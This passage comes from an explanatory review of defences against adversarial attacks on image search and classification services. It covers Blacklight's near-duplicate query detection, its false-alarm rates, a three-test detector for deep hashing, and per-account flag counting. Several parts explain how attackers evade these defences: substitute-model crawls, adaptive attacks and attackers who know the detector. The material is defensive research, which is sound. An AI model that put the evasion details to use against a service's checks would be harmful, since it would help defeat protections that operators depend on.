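| Boundary Attack | 42 | 95.1% | 67,356 |

Blacklight took longest to detect the Boundary Attack on all four tasks (18 to 42 queries), and it flagged only about 64% of that attack's queries on the three tasks with smaller images. When the service rejected the flagged queries, none of the eight attacks succeeded on any task.

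The tests closest to QAIR used two attacks that start with an adversarial image from a substitute model and improve it with queries. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected all of these attacks after two queries. Li, Shan and colleagues also removed queries from recorded attacks to imitate attacks that finish within 50 queries. The detection rate stayed at 100% for four attacks and was 89% for the Boundary Attack.

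These experiments covered image and text classifiers, not retrieval. The fingerprint depends only on the pixels, so a search service could use Blacklight without changing its network. The Order Attack and BACH should be easy to detect because they send dozens of noisy copies of one image at every step. Detecting QAIR is less certain because it takes a few large steps. If Blacklight caught it after two queries, the attacker would have seen little more than the original results and those of one trial, and would have to rely on the substitute model for the rest of the attack.

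### False alarms on a shopping site

With the 25-entry threshold, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless queries on the four test sets. Li, Shan and colleagues then tested harder cases, submitting 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search keywords, such as "teapot". The false-alarm rate averaged 0.37% and ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On more than half a million frames from YouTube videos, the rate was 1.74%. An ordinary perceptual hash, designed to match altered copies of a picture, flagged over 10% of the Flickr images and 67% of the video frames.

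A shopping site would probably have more false alarms than the Flickr test did, since the researchers removed exact copies, about 1,000 per keyword, before running it. On a shopping site, many customers may search with the same catalogue photo, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that different sellers on JD reuse the same product picture. The operator could exempt exact copies, because an attacker learns nothing from resending an identical file if the system always returns the same results. Copies that other websites have recompressed are harder to exempt because they differ slightly from one another, as an attacker's queries do.

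Even when the false-alarm rate is low, many flagged queries can be harmless. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and 1,000 of them belong to attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.37%, it flags about 3,700 harmless queries a day. Even if it also catches every attack query, nearly four in five flags are mistakes.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from fixed cameras. On average, 31% of the queries that Blacklight flagged on CIFAR-10 and 42% of those on ImageNet were harmless, and most of these were camera stills.

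The proposed remedy is a second, statistical check for a trend in the classifier's confidence across any run of at least 15 similar images. Confidence tends to drift in one direction during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but it goes up and down without a trend across a series of camera stills. The check cut the share of flagged runs that were harmless to zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet.

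A retrieval service could track how many of the first query's results remain in each later list, instead of class confidence, which it doesn't have. During a successful QAIR attack, this number falls to zero. A customer who photographs the same lamp five times should not cause this decline. Nobody seems to have tried this method, and it might detect the most efficient attacks too late, since Lee and colleagues needed about 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet.

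Li, Shan and colleagues found Blacklight robust to the adaptive attacks they devised, but Lee and colleagues point out that later adaptive attackers have weakened detectors of this kind.

### A crawl contains no near-duplicates

The crawl that Li and colleagues used to train QAIR's substitute model would probably escape all these detectors. Nearly all its queries are ordinary gallery images chosen to differ from one another, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates would find almost none. This is an inference from how the detectors work, not an experimental result, but Li, Shan and colleagues say that Blacklight can't stop attacks computed on a substitute model.

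Li, Shan and colleagues suggest pairing Blacklight with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they combined it with three adversarially trained networks, and a substitute-model attack never succeeded. The accuracy lost through adversarial training would make this combination harder to justify for retrieval.

The daily limit at least slows the crawl, which also follows a pattern that an operator could look for without comparing any pixels. After the first query, the attacker submits only pictures that the service returned shortly before. Shoppers do this too when they click on a result to see similar products, but an account that does it 1,110 times in a row would stand out.

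### Checking a single query

Some detectors don't need a record of past queries. In *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023) built one for deep hashing that rejects a query if it fails any of three tests. The detector is unsupervised because they set its thresholds using only ordinary images, without examples of attacks.

The first test measures the average Hamming distance between the query's code and those of its top results. An ordinary query has close neighbours. An untargeted attack pushes the code as far as possible from its original value, often to where no stored codes are nearby. In a 64-bit system with many well-separated classes, the codes of two classes differ in about 32 bits. If an attack flips all 64 bits of a code, the new code is also about 32 bits from every other class, and almost always between 20 and 44. Top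 results that far away are a clear sign of a possible attack.

The second test adds up how far each of the network's outputs, before the sign function, is from the nearer of +1 and −1. If an ordinary image gives four outputs of 0.9, −0.7, 0.8 and −0.95, the distances are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, which total 0.65. A targeted attack pushes every output towards the matching bit of the target's code, so the total is close to zero. The detector therefore rejects images whose total is suspiciously low.

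The third test blurs the image slightly and runs it through the network again. An ordinary photograph should get nearly the same code, but blurring often destroys the fine pattern an attack depends on.

Xiao and colleagues set the thresholds to reject 5% of ordinary images, then attacked a ResNet-50 hashing network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detector missed, first with blurring alone and then with all three tests.

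| Dataset | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6%, 7.5% | 26.9%, 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.8%, 0.4% | 4.5%, 0.3% |
| MS-COCO | 0%, 0% | 2.1%, 1.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.2%, 0% | 4.3%, 1.3% |

The full detector caught at least 92.5% of the attacked images in every case, and it missed under 0.5% of those from a third attack, an untargeted one designed to make the smallest possible change. The extra tests help most against targeted attacks, whose many steps produce images that survive blurring.

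Detection was much weaker against attackers who had the model's weights and knew about the detector. At the attackers' best setting, the detector caught only about 40% of the attacked images, although only about 45% of attempts produced a working image. If it caught the same share of the working images, roughly 27% of attempts both worked and escaped detection.

All the attacks in these tests used exact gradients. The detector examines only the image, so it could also catch images prepared on a substitute model, which Blacklight can't. But it may do less well against query attacks. The untargeted attack in the tests moved the code as far as it could, while a decision-based attack ends with the original results only just outside the list. The resulting image's code may still have fairly close neighbours, in which case the first test would not flag it.

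An operator of embedding-based search could adapt the distance and blurring tests, but not the test that compares values with hash bits, because embeddings have no hash bits.

### Counting flagged queries separately

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for rejecting single queries on a busy service, because it would turn away 50,000 of every million ordinary searches. Counting flags per account is more reliable. If each ordinary search has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a customer who makes 20 searches has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting five or more flags. An attacker whose altered images nearly all trigger the detector would reach five almost immediately. In practice, flags are less independent because one customer's photos tend to resemble each other, so the operator would have to set the threshold from actual traffic.

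*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) supports keeping such a count. It gives the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about five to ten explicit images. About half the queries in an ordinary decision-based attack would count as explicit, so the attacker would lose the account after roughly 20 posts.

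The same approach would suit the copyright check in the QAIR paper. A platform could count refused designs separately from accepted ones and suspend an account after ten refusals. QAIR would reach that limit faster than a decision-based attack because it starts from an exact copy, and nearly all its attempts before the last are refused. The platform would still need to limit total queries, since some attacks that avoid flagged queries send about a million unflagged ones for every hundred flagged. Neither limit would catch a plagiarist who perfects the copy on a substitute model and submits it once.
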